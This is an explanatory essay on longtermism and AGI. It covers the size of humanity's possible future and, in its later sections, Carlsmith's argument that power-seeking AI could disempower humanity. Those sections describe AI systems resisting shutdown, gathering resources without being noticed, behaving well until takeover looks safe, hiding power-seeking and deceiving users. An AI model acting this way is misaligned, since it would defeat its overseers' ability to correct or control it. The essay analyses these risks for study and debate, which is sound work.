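# Longtermism and AGI: how advanced AI could decide the value of humanity's future

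## What are longtermism, existential catastrophe and AGI?

Longtermism is the view that making the far future go well is a key moral priority. It began in academic philosophy, much of it at Oxford, and now guides what some philanthropists and researchers choose to work on. Many longtermists focus mostly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all or nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. They think AGI could arrive within decades or even years, and that what happens then may determine how good or bad the rest of history will be.

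### Longtermism and strong longtermism

Longtermism starts from the idea that all the consequences of an action matter, whenever they occur. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) imagine a choice between sparing one person torture in ten years and sparing two people the same torture in a hundred years, with nothing else at stake. They think one should clearly save the two. Economists discount future money, but largely because people expect to be richer later, and an extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one. That reason does not apply to pain. If future people greatly outnumber present ones, as they well might, most of the people whose lives we could affect have not been born yet.

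A longtermist can accept all this and still rank the far future as one priority among several. Strong longtermists hold that effects on the far future are the most important feature of today's most important decisions. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) states this as a two-part thesis about decisions such as which career to take up, or how a society or an individual should spend money that could support any cause. The first part is that any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future. The second is that any such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The far future begins at some surprisingly distant date, say a hundred years from now. Greaves and MacAskill judge options by their prospects, given what people know when they decide, and not by how things turn out.

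A simple example shows how both parts can follow from a single ratio. Suppose the most good anyone could do over the next century is 1 unit, and the most good anyone could do after that, without harming the near future on balance, is 100 units. An option within 10% of the best overall must then deliver at least 90 units. The near future can supply only 1 of these, so at least 89 must come from the far future. Greaves and MacAskill have to exclude options that do net harm in the near term, because a ruinous sacrifice today might be best for the far future and still be a poor choice overall. The dispute is therefore about whether the ratio is really that large. As a rough upper limit on how much near-term good money can do, they use antimalarial bednets, which save a life for about $4,000 on average.

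This is a thesis about which options are better, and it leaves open what anyone has a duty to do. To derive a duty, Greaves and colleagues add the principle that a person must take an action if its effects are far better than those of the alternatives and it requires little more sacrifice. For example, a person must wade into a pond to save a drowning child, but not to fetch a child's football. They think longtermist work is more like saving the drowning child.

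Strong longtermism may also require less than its critics fear. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) observe that the standard argument concerns only a few kinds of decision-maker (philanthropists, people choosing careers, some policymakers) and one kind of action, reducing risks from advanced technology. The argument could stop working once the world spent, say, 2% of its GDP on those risks, because the best opportunities would be gone. They call this the minimal form. On the expansive form, the far future is the main consideration in nearly every choice anyone makes, and would remain so even if society redirected more than half of world GDP towards it. They consider the case for the expansive form much more speculative. Almost everything longtermists say about AGI needs only the minimal form.

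### Where the idea came from

Derek Parfit closed *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He supposed that most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps a billion more.

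Nick Bostrom brought the term "existential risk" into use in a 2002 paper, where he also proposed Maxipok, the rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that total utilitarianism, the theory that we should bring about as much wellbeing as possible, implies that we should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. In his 2013 doctoral thesis, Nick Beckstead started from somewhat broader assumptions and argued that what matters most in expectation is the general trajectory along which our descendants develop over millions, billions or trillions of years. That wording also covers trajectory changes, the longtermist term for lasting changes in how good the future is that don't come from preventing an existential catastrophe.

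William MacAskill and Toby Ord coined the word "longtermism" around 2017. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) assessed the existential risks individually and ranked AI that does not share human values as the largest this century. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) made the case for longtermism to general readers and emphasised the values that a surviving civilisation would end up with more than Bostrom had.

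### Expected value and whose wellbeing counts

Nobody knows how long humanity will last, so longtermists work with expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300 has an expected value of 0.01 × £300, or £3. Greaves and colleagues calculate the expected number of future people in the same way and, on assumptions they consider cautious, get 100 trillion. Suppose £1 billion of grants could lower the chance of an AI catastrophe that makes the future nearly worthless by 0.001 percentage points, or one in a hundred thousand. One hundred-thousandth of 100 trillion is 1 billion, so each pound would do as much good in expectation as saving one life, and a £10,000 donation would do as much as saving 10,000. The best short-term charities save about 4 lives for that sum. The 0.001 figure is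 an assumption, and the result scales directly with it. If the grants reduced the risk by a thousandth as much, the donation would do as much good as saving 10 lives, which is much closer to the charities' 4.

The calculation also treats a life that never begins as a loss comparable to a death. On the total view, this is right, because an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains, including the wellbeing of added people. People who hold a person-affecting view disagree. They think outcomes matter only through their effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, so we have reason to make people's lives go well but no reason to create extra people with good lives. On their view, extinction would be terrible for those who died in it, but the absence of later generations would wrong nobody. Greaves and colleagues reply that people with this view should still be strong longtermists,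 because advanced AI could affect how well future people live as well as whether there are any.

### Existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. An existential risk is a risk of such an event. People often use "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably, but the difference matters a lot for AGI.

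An existential catastrophe can happen without extinction if humanity permanently loses most of its potential. For example, a single regime could take control of the whole world, crush all opposition with automated surveillance and police, and last as long as humanity does. People would survive, perhaps in large numbers, but they could never achieve nearly everything that would otherwise have been possible, including discovering that the regime's values were mistaken. An AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over civilisation against human wishes, could also be a catastrophe of this kind. The systems might keep some billions of people fed and comfortable on Earth but use the rest of the accessible universe in ways that benefit no one.

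The human species could also disappear without an existential catastrophe. Over many thousands of years, people might willingly give way to descendants who belong to another species, or to digital minds, which are conscious or otherwise morally significant beings that run on computers. If those successors flourished, Earth-originating intelligent life would have survived and kept its potential. Greaves and MacAskill allow for this by using "human" for any descendants of comparable moral status, including non-biological ones. If an AI takeover killed everyone and left a thriving civilisation of machines, whether this counted as an existential catastrophe would depend on the value of that civilisation, which philosophers disagree about.

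An existential catastrophe has to be permanent as well as severe. A world tyranny that fell after three centuries would be among the worst events in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if civilisation recovered fully. Greaves and colleagues illustrate permanence with a golf ball on a windy putting green. The wind pushes the ball back and forth across the turf, so a nudge now has little predictable effect on where it will be in an hour. But if the ball drops into a hole, it stays there. They call extinction and other lasting conditions persistent states. Lock-in is the corresponding event, after which some important feature of the long-run future is very unlikely to change. Most effects of what people do today fade within decades, like the effect of a nudge on the turf, so longtermists look for persistent states.

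### AGI and superintelligence

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. AGI is less capable, but many researchers expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI, because an AI that can do all cognitive work can also do AI research and so help build its successors.

Greaves and colleagues give two reasons why such systems might have lasting effects where earlier inventions did not. First, highly capable AI may come to make important decisions on behalf of individuals, companies and governments. Second, an AI system need not age or die, and an operator or the system itself can copy its code from one machine to the next. It could therefore pursue the same aims indefinitely, whereas a human dictator's aims usually fade after the dictator's death. This would be welcome if the aims were good. Much of the worry concerns misalignment, in which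 an AI system pursues goals its designers did not intend, but a system that faithfully carried out a tyrant's wishes could last just as long.

### The general argument

The reasoning that leads from longtermism to AGI has four premises.

1. The future may be vast. It could contain far more lives than the present and the past together, so most of what is at stake morally may lie more than a century ahead.
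2. AGI may arrive soon, within the lifetimes of people now alive and possibly within a few years.
3. AGI could settle the future's course. It could end civilisation, fix its values and institutions in place, make it lastingly better or worse, or protect it from other dangers.
4. People today can affect which of these happens, and can tell well enough which of their actions help.

If all four premises hold, work on how AGI goes is among the most valuable work people can do, and according to strong longtermism it may be more valuable than anything they could do for the present alone. Greaves and Tarsney give a more general version of this argument that covers technological risks from nuclear weapons and biotechnology as well as AI. The AGI version differs mainly in its third premise, which covers much more than extinction.

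Rejecting each premise changes the argument in a different way. Without the first, AGI would still matter enormously to people alive today, but the case for working on it would rest only on present interests. Without the third, AGI would be another powerful technology whose effects fade or mix with those of everything else. Someone who accepted the first three but rejected the fourth would believe that something momentous was coming and that effort spent on it was wasted. The second premise is mainly about timing. If AGI were two centuries away, it might be sensible to save money for later, and Greaves and colleagues suggest a fund that would pay out when a good opportunity arose, for instance shortly before advanced AI was widely deployed.

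### How soon AGI may arrive

As of mid-November 2026, published AGI forecasts run from next year into the 2030s, partly because forecasters are predicting different milestones. The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The group counts a system as AGI if it matches or beats the best human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the chance of such AI before 2028 at 35% to 65% in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They also expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much, and they are much earlier than the group's previous forecasts in August. According to the update, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who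 expected the fastest progress, then gave the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The evidence that did most to change the group's mind came from inside Anthropic, an AI developer. On 5 November the research nonprofit METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks that four of its researchers spent at the company. They concluded, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) recounts, that AI progress at Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI itself. Outsiders cannot check much of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Nine months earlier, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) had given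 a date about five years later than Lifland's group now expects for its superhuman researcher. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmark trends mislead. He finds from OpenAI's own records of real research work that the length of task its AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the fast forecasts imply. Slower forecasts have also done poorly of late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the past 18 months. He found that "superforecasters", people with excellent records in predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts were closer but still too slow. The AI commentator Zvi takes a position between these in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. He gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat less than even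 odds, and advises against any plan that depends on whether it arrives that year.

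## How large could humanity's future be, and how much does AI add to the estimate?

Researchers estimate how many people are still to live by multiplying how long humanity might last by how many people might live in an average century. Nobody knows either figure, so they work through scenarios, from a future spent entirely on Earth to one spread over billions of galaxies. Newberry (2021) found no serious earlier attempt to estimate the expected total and made one himself in *How many lives does the future hold?*, which he calls a working draft. Greaves and MacAskill take their scenarios from him.

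### A future on Earth

Newberry estimates that humanity would last 1 million years, or 10,000 centuries, if it never left Earth. *Homo sapiens* has already survived for more than 200,000 years, which would be very surprising if natural disasters had a high chance of wiping it out in any given year. Newberry cites a calculation by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that, on this evidence, the species should last at least another 87,000 years on average if natural causes were the only threat. Other benchmarks are longer. Mammal species last 1 to 10 million years on average, mass extinctions happen every 30 to 100 million years, and the Earth should stay habitable for humans for about a billion years.

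He uses a United Nations projection that the world's population will level off at about 11 billion by 2100. Most estimates of how many people the planet can sustain are above 4 billion, and some run to hundreds of billions. He treats 11 billion as the number of lives per century, which implies that people live for about 100 years. Over 10,000 centuries that makes 110 trillion lives, or roughly 10¹⁴ (1 followed by 14 zeros). About 100 billion people have lived so far, so there would be about a thousand future people for every person who has lived.

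Humanity could also destroy itself long before any natural disaster did. Most of the forecasts Newberry collects put the risk of extinction over the next hundred years between 1% and 20%. He thinks this barely affects the estimate, because a 20% chance of extinction reduces the expected total by only a fifth, whereas better protection could extend humanity's time on Earth to hundreds of millions of years. He is right if only one century is dangerous, but if a 20% risk recurred every century, humanity would last only about five more centuries on average. The estimate therefore depends on a decent chance that the risk eventually falls.

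### The six scenarios

In the Solar System, energy limits the population. People would live in space habitats powered by sunlight that now misses the Earth. The Sun gives out about two billion times as much power as the Earth receives, so at 11 billion people per Earth's worth of sunlight, it could support about 2 × 10¹⁹ people. Such a civilisation might last from a million years to the 5 billion years the Sun has left, and Newberry takes the midpoint. For the Milky Way, he scales up by the number of stars and uses the end of star formation, about 10 trillion years away, as the upper limit on duration.

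The digital scenarios assume that a computer could run a conscious mind on the 20 watts that a human brain uses. If 1% of the sunlight falling on Earth powered such minds, it could run roughly 100 trillion of them at once. Greaves and MacAskill use these six scenarios:

| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
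| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

Newberry rounds to powers of ten, so a tenfold mismatch between rows isn't significant. But his figure of 10²⁵ biological lives per century for the Milky Way looks wrong. He describes multiplying the Solar System's capacity by the number of stars in the galaxy, which is at least 100 billion. That gives about 10³⁰ lives per century and a total of roughly 10⁴¹. Correcting the figure would strengthen the longtermist argument, but it would also change how much digital minds appear to add.

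He also has two larger scenarios, in which civilisation spreads to other galaxies. They come to 10⁴⁵ biological lives or 10⁵⁴ digital ones.

### Why the largest scenario dominates

Suppose someone gives biological settlement of the Milky Way a probability of 0.01%. That scenario then adds 0.01% of 10³⁶, or 10³², to the expected number of lives. Giving the remaining 99.99% to the Earth-only scenario adds about 10¹⁴, which is a billion billion times smaller. Dividing that 99.99% differently among the smaller futures would therefore barely change the total.

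The expected number can therefore be enormous even if the most likely outcome is early extinction. A 50% chance that nobody lives after us only halves the expected number. Greaves and MacAskill compare this with the effect of a small chance of a much larger future. Suppose we expect humanity to last 1 million years, with 10 billion lives in each century. A 1% chance that it will instead last 100 million years, with a trillion lives in each century, multiplies the expected number by 100.

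They conclude that any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴. They also run their argument on 10¹⁸, which requires only a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System, and on the Earth-only 10¹⁴, so that it doesn't depend entirely on small probabilities of speculative futures. *Strong longtermism is simply correct*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that disputing the size of the future is not a promising way to resist longtermism, because even a one in 10¹⁶ probability that the future holds 10⁵⁶ people gives an expected 10⁴⁰ people. This also suggests that such estimates mostly reflect the largest future someone is willing to consider.

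Newberry tries to show that even a sceptic should expect a vast future. His sceptic rules out settling the Milky Way, gives humanity a one-in-ten-thousand chance of settling the Solar System, and expects digital minds to get a trillionth of all resources. Newberry reports that this sceptic should still expect 10²⁸ lives. His inputs don't seem to support that total, since one ten-thousandth of the Solar System's 10²⁷ lives is 10²³, and the digital minds add almost nothing. But 10²³ is still a billion times the Earth-only figure.

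A more radical objection, the Doomsday Argument, is that we should give huge futures far smaller probabilities than these. If everyone who will ever live stood in a line in order of birth, and we were equally likely to be anywhere in it, there would be a 90% chance that we were not in the first tenth. Since about 100 billion people have already lived, there would then be a 90% chance that the total will be under 1 trillion.

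Newberry replies that philosophers dispute the Doomsday Argument. Some think each of us was more likely to exist if more people ever live, which would exactly cancel the argument's effect. He adds that the argument implies an infinite expected number of people. A total ten times larger is ten times less likely, so each tenfold step adds the same amount to the expected value, and the steps never end. This second reply works only if the future has no maximum size. If the total could not exceed 10⁵⁴, the expected number would be only about 10¹³, less than the Earth-only estimate. The larger figures therefore hold only if the Doomsday Argument is mistaken or other evidence outweighs it.

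### How much AI adds

AI could enlarge the future by making digital minds possible, and by making it easier to settle space. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, gave an early estimate of what digital minds would add. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, and made the following calculation:

10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second per star ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per second per brain = 10³⁸ minds

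The figure for each star assumes a planet-sized computer, built with very advanced nanotechnology, that runs on the star's energy. The figure for the brain was a typical estimate of its processing power at the time. The result was 10³⁸ lives per century, which he presented as the number lost for each century that settlement is delayed, though he concluded that safety matters far more than speed. For readers who doubted that minds could run on computers, he assumed 10 billion biological people per star, which gives 10²³ people.

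Bostrom and Newberry reach similar figures for digital minds from different assumptions. The Sun gives out about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, so Bostrom's 10²⁵ minds per star would have about 40 watts each, double the power of a human brain. Newberry assumes 20 watts per mind but uses only 1% of the starlight, and gets about 2 × 10²³ minds. Their estimates for biological people differ far more. Bostrom's 10 billion per star would fit on one planet, while Newberry's 2 × 10¹⁹ would need habitats that caught nearly all the star's light.

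How much digital minds add to the estimate depends mainly on how many biological people we assume a star could support. On Bostrom's figures, there could be 10¹⁵ digital minds for each biological person. On Newberry's, a biological person needs about 15 megawatts of sunlight and a digital mind about 2 kilowatts, so the ratio is roughly 7,500 to one at any scale. The table shows a billion to one for the Milky Way only because of the apparent error in the biological row.

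AI also makes the larger scenarios more likely. A trip between groups of galaxies takes millions of years, and Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, thinks it would be particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans. Travelling very close to the speed of light would shorten the trip for those on board, but it would take a huge amount of energy, make collisions with dust far more dangerous and make the craft very hard to stop. As *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel* points out, computers can survive larger accelerations than people. They may also be able to keep working for longer, and digital minds could live in many places where people could not.

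This second effect is limited because a probability cannot exceed 100%. If someone thought that settling the Milky Way had a 0.01% chance with human crews and a 50% chance with AI, the effect would multiply their expected total by 5,000. If they already gave human crews a 50% chance, it could at most double the total.

### How many galaxies are within reach

Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach. Ord calculates that a light signal leaving Earth today could eventually reach only galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years. He calls this region the affectable universe. It contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars in about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a telescope image, already lie outside this region, according to *The Expanding Universe*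 (2025), an astrophysics encyclopedia chapter.

Spacecraft would reach less than this. Halving their speed halves the distance they can cover, which cuts the volume to an eighth. At half the speed of light they could get to about 2.5 billion galaxies, and at a tenth of it to about 20 million. Below about 0.2% of light speed they might never leave the Milky Way. Starting late would matter much less than travelling slowly. Ord finds that about three galaxies become unreachable each year, which is one part in 5 billion of the affectable universe, so a delay of 10 million years would lose about 0.2%.

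All this assumes the standard model of cosmology, in which the dark energy that drives the expansion has a constant density. *Dark Energy After DESI DR2* (Turyshev, 2026) reviews the second data release from a large galaxy survey and finds a mild mismatch with this model, which dark energy that changes over time might explain. It also works out how errors in measuring supernovae could bias such a result. The number of reachable galaxies would stay finite as long as the expansion kept accelerating, but the limit would disappear if the acceleration eventually stopped. If dark energy grew denser instead, the expansion could tear galaxies and even atoms apart at some finite date, and no scenario could last beyond it.

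The digital totals could also be far too low. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is cooling. Ord calculates that a civilisation could perform up to a trillion times as much computation with the same energy if it waited 500 billion years. He treats this as an upper bound because hardware might not work reliably at such low temperatures, and he notes that other researchers have questioned whether waiting helps.

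### Would digital minds be conscious?

Greaves and MacAskill think digital minds could be conscious, because the leading theories in philosophy of mind do not treat consciousness as essentially biological. The best-known opponent of this view was the philosopher John Searle, who held that consciousness depends on the biology of the brain. He argued that simulating a mind does not make it conscious, just as simulating a rainstorm does not make anyone wet.

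Ordinary doubt about whether digital minds could be conscious still leaves the expected total above every biological total in the table. Giving digital consciousness a 1% chance, for example, reduces 10⁴⁵ to 10⁴³. The expected total falls to the biological figures only if a person is almost certain that digital minds could not be conscious. Even then, AI could help biological people settle space.

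AGI could arrive without settling whether AI systems are persons in the moral sense. Newberry treats digital persons as less likely than AGI, because a system might do every kind of cognitive work and still not be a person in that sense. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2025) estimates how many digital minds there may be in the coming decades, but it defines them by observable traits such as agency, personality and intelligence. A system could have all of these traits without feeling anything, so counting such systems doesn't settle the question either.

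Even if digital minds are conscious, it is unclear how to count them. Newberry counts in "human-life-equivalents" and assumes that this unit will still make sense over cosmic periods. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How big is the cosmic endowment* objects that digital minds could be practically immortal, easy to copy and capable of far greater pleasure or pain than people. It is also not obvious whether a thousand copies of one mind, all thinking the same thoughts, are a thousand lives or one. Depending on how digital minds are counted, the same computers could hold many more or far fewer lives than the table shows.

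### Would people settle space?

Greaves and MacAskill argue that it would be overconfident to be nearly certain that humanity won't settle space, since there is no known scientific obstacle. The two Voyager probes have already left the Solar System, and Newberry notes that nuclear propulsion could in principle reach a few per cent of the speed of light. At 1% of light speed, a craft would cross the Milky Way in about 10 million years, a tiny fraction of the trillions of years in that scenario. For travel between galaxies, he relies on *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013) by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who found such travel achievable with standard physics. He gives such theoretical work less weight than the evidence from probes.

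This evidence concerns whether settlers could get there. The table's figures also assume that they would go on to fill nearly every star system with habitats, but they might instead live only on planets. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate of more than 250 million rocky planets in the habitable zones of the Milky Way's stars. If each held 10 billion people for a billion years, the total would be about 2.5 × 10²⁵ lives. That is 250 billion times the Earth-only estimate but 40 billion times smaller than the table's figure for the Milky Way.

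People might also choose not to fill the space available. Birth rates tend to fall as societies get richer, and Greaves and MacAskill mention a conjecture that world population will decline indefinitely after it peaks, however many people the Earth could support. If that continued in space, a civilisation could spread across the galaxy and still have a small population. Birth rates would limit the number of digital minds much less, because anyone with a spare computer could copy one.

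### Would other civilisations use the same resources?

The estimates treat the rest of the universe as empty. If aliens would settle the same galaxies in our absence, the loss from human extinction would be smaller than the tables imply. Bostrom acknowledges this in a footnote. He counted only one supercluster partly because it is less certain that nobody else would settle a larger region first.

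Aliens could also limit how far a surviving humanity expands. In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2016) models the consequences of seeing another civilisation spreading through distant galaxies. He finds that almost any plausible sighting would mean less room for us, even if the civilisation were extremely far away. Seeing no such civilisation is only limited reassurance. Ord points out that a civilisation expanding at close to the speed of light would arrive soon after its light did, and that one wishing to stay hidden could delay any activity visible from a distance.

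Suppose that, if humans went extinct, aliens would eventually settle 90% of the space humans could have settled, and that their lives would be just as good. The loss in the Milky Way scenario would then be 10³⁵ lives rather than 10³⁶. It would fall to the Earth-only figure only if aliens replaced all but one part in 10²² of the lives humanity would have produced. The objection matters more for the intergalactic totals, because a region of 20 billion galaxies has far more places where another civilisation could arise than the Milky Way does, and it barely matters for a future confined to the Solar System.

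Humanity might also be the first to expand through the galaxy. Karnofsky (2021) doubts that this would necessarily be good, especially if it prevented other forms of life from ever emerging. Some of the lives in the estimate would then take the place of alien lives instead of adding to the total.

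## How could AGI cause an existential catastrophe?

AGI could cause an existential catastrophe by taking power from the people trying to control it. It could also cause one while following instructions, if a small group used it to seize power or if people handed over so much work and so many decisions to AI that they lost their influence over the future. Most writing on AI risk concerns the first possibility, in which misaligned systems take power for themselves. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has given one of the most detailed arguments for that risk.

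### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. The systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would allow them to do. A system could meet these conditions without being AGI, because it might hack brilliantly and do much else badly. The argument has six premises about the period up to 2070:

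1. Possibility: It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. Incentives: People have strong incentives to build them.
3. Alignment difficulty: Building systems that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. High-impact failures: Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, and together they do more than $1 trillion of damage.
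5. Disempowerment: This power-seeking grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe: That loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the results:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

This 5% estimate dates from April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and is now mostly of historical interest. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised it to more than 10%. He called the original numbers unstable and pointed out that the people he talked to most about AI risk already worried about it. He also thought the product of the premises' probabilities was slightly too low, because a catastrophe could happen even if one premise were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

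An AI system could seek power without hating anyone. Suppose a company tells one to maximise the company's profits over the next ten years. Money, computing power and influence over regulators would all help, and the system couldn't earn anything if someone switched it off. Many other goals would give it the same reasons to gain power and avoid shutdown, an idea researchers call instrumental convergence. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with radioactive contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to stop the people cleaning it up.

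### Objections to each premise

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters for their own probabilities. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
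| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought dangerous systems more likely than Carlsmith did, but they were far more confident that people would contain them. Their answers also illustrate a problem with Carlsmith's method of multiplying the probabilities of six steps. Doing so gives about 0.2%, but they gave 1% when asked about all six together. Part of the gap may arise because the product of medians need not equal the median of the products. Forecasters may also avoid giving any single step a very high probability, which would lower the total for arguments with more steps. Nate Soares, an AI researcher who thinks catastrophe very likely, makes this last objection to the method.

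The usual objection to the possibility premise, that such systems were many decades away, is much harder to maintain now that serious forecasters expect AGI within a few years. An objection Carlsmith raised to the incentives premise has also weakened. He suggested that collections of specialised tools might do the valuable work without any system that planned and understood power, but companies have since invested heavily in agents that plan and act over long periods.

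The alignment premise rests partly on cases where training went wrong. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for minimising the number of dry tomatoes it could see learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys when they were plentiful, and ignored the chests. Carlsmith's main reason for doubting the premise is that developers may not need to get a system's goals exactly right. If they trained strongly against every sign of power-seeking and limited what the system could do, it might behave well enough in practice. One reply is that such training could teach a system to hide power-seeking instead of removing it.

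The best reason to doubt that failures would cause $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is that smaller failures would probably come first and serve as warnings. Companies would have strong commercial and legal reasons to fix them. Carlsmith still gave the $1 trillion premise a probability of 65%, because developers differ widely in how careful they are and the careful ones would feel pressure to keep up with the rest.

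An AI failure that cost a trillion dollars would still leave humanity far from powerless. To take over, a system would need computing power and money, and probably also factories, weapons or human helpers. It would have to get them without people noticing, or despite their efforts to stop it. Its opponents would have AI systems of their own. Carlsmith worries that capabilities could grow faster than people could respond, and that a system might behave well for years after its release, until taking power looked safe. Precautions could also make well-behaved systems more expensive or less capable, which would put their users at a disadvantage.

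The catastrophe premise is false if AI systems would create a good future without us, a possibility discussed in the section on AI-controlled futures. Carlsmith gave less weight to the superforecasters' 40% estimate for this premise because he sees it as largely an ethical question, where forecasting skill is less relevant.

### Would most goals lead an AI to disempower humanity?

The most developed recent objection concerns the AI systems' motives. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would help an agent achieve many goals, but denies that this makes the agent likely to pursue power, let alone enough power to disempower humanity. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To support Carlsmith's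 argument, someone has to show that AI systems would care so little about humans that they would accept our permanent disempowerment to achieve their goals.

A misaligned AI would not necessarily cause a catastrophe. Thorstad notes that a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would have reason to fear it. A system would be dangerous if it gave very little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or so much weight to another goal that it outweighed any harm to people. He thinks the classic examples of training gone wrong come from very simple systems and fall far short of misalignment this severe.

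In a famous thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives tumours to every living person so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put this case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, and it answered that it would refuse, because the aim was to relieve suffering. He takes this as evidence that language models understand instructions far too well to make Russell's mistake.

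This is good evidence against the old fear that a system would take instructions absurdly literally. It is much weaker evidence of what a capable agent would do, because a system that meant to deceive its users would give the same reassuring answer, and because people often do things they know are wrong.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to support instrumental convergence with a mathematical proof in 2021. They model an agent that moves between states of the world and receives a reward in each. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. They define the power of a state *s* as follows:

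Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V\*(*s*) is the maximum discounted reward the agent could collect starting from *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Power is therefore the agent's average ability to achieve the goals it might have. The first factor keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues prove that under most ways of shuffling rewards among states, states with more options have at least as much power as those with fewer. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good, or move to one of three other states and stay there. If we shuffle four different rewards among these four states, shutdown gets the highest reward in only a quarter of the shuffles. With 99 other states instead of three, that share falls to 1%. In this sense most reward functions favour avoiding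 shutdown, and Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would also tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

Thorstad raises three problems. First, an agent that avoids shutdown doesn't necessarily want to disempower anyone. Second, the same reasoning implies that developers could remove the danger by replacing the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it does nothing but count sheep. Because the network contains so many states, most ways of shuffling rewards among states would favour entering it. If a sophisticated agent would see that these states were much alike and ignore their number, then we can't use the number of states to predict whether it would avoid shutdown either. Third, developers don't choose goals by shuffling rewards at random, so the behaviour of most imaginable agents is a poor guide to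 the agents that training produces.

These objections seem to refute the argument from the theorem to takeover, but they do not show that training will give AI systems safe goals. The alignment premise therefore depends on how real systems behave.

### What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 supports

As recently as 2023, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* found no public example of an AI system seeking power because of misaligned goals. The review treats situational awareness as a precondition for the danger. A system with situational awareness knows that it is an AI and can tell whether it is still in training. Without that knowledge, a system could not easily behave well only while its developers were testing it.

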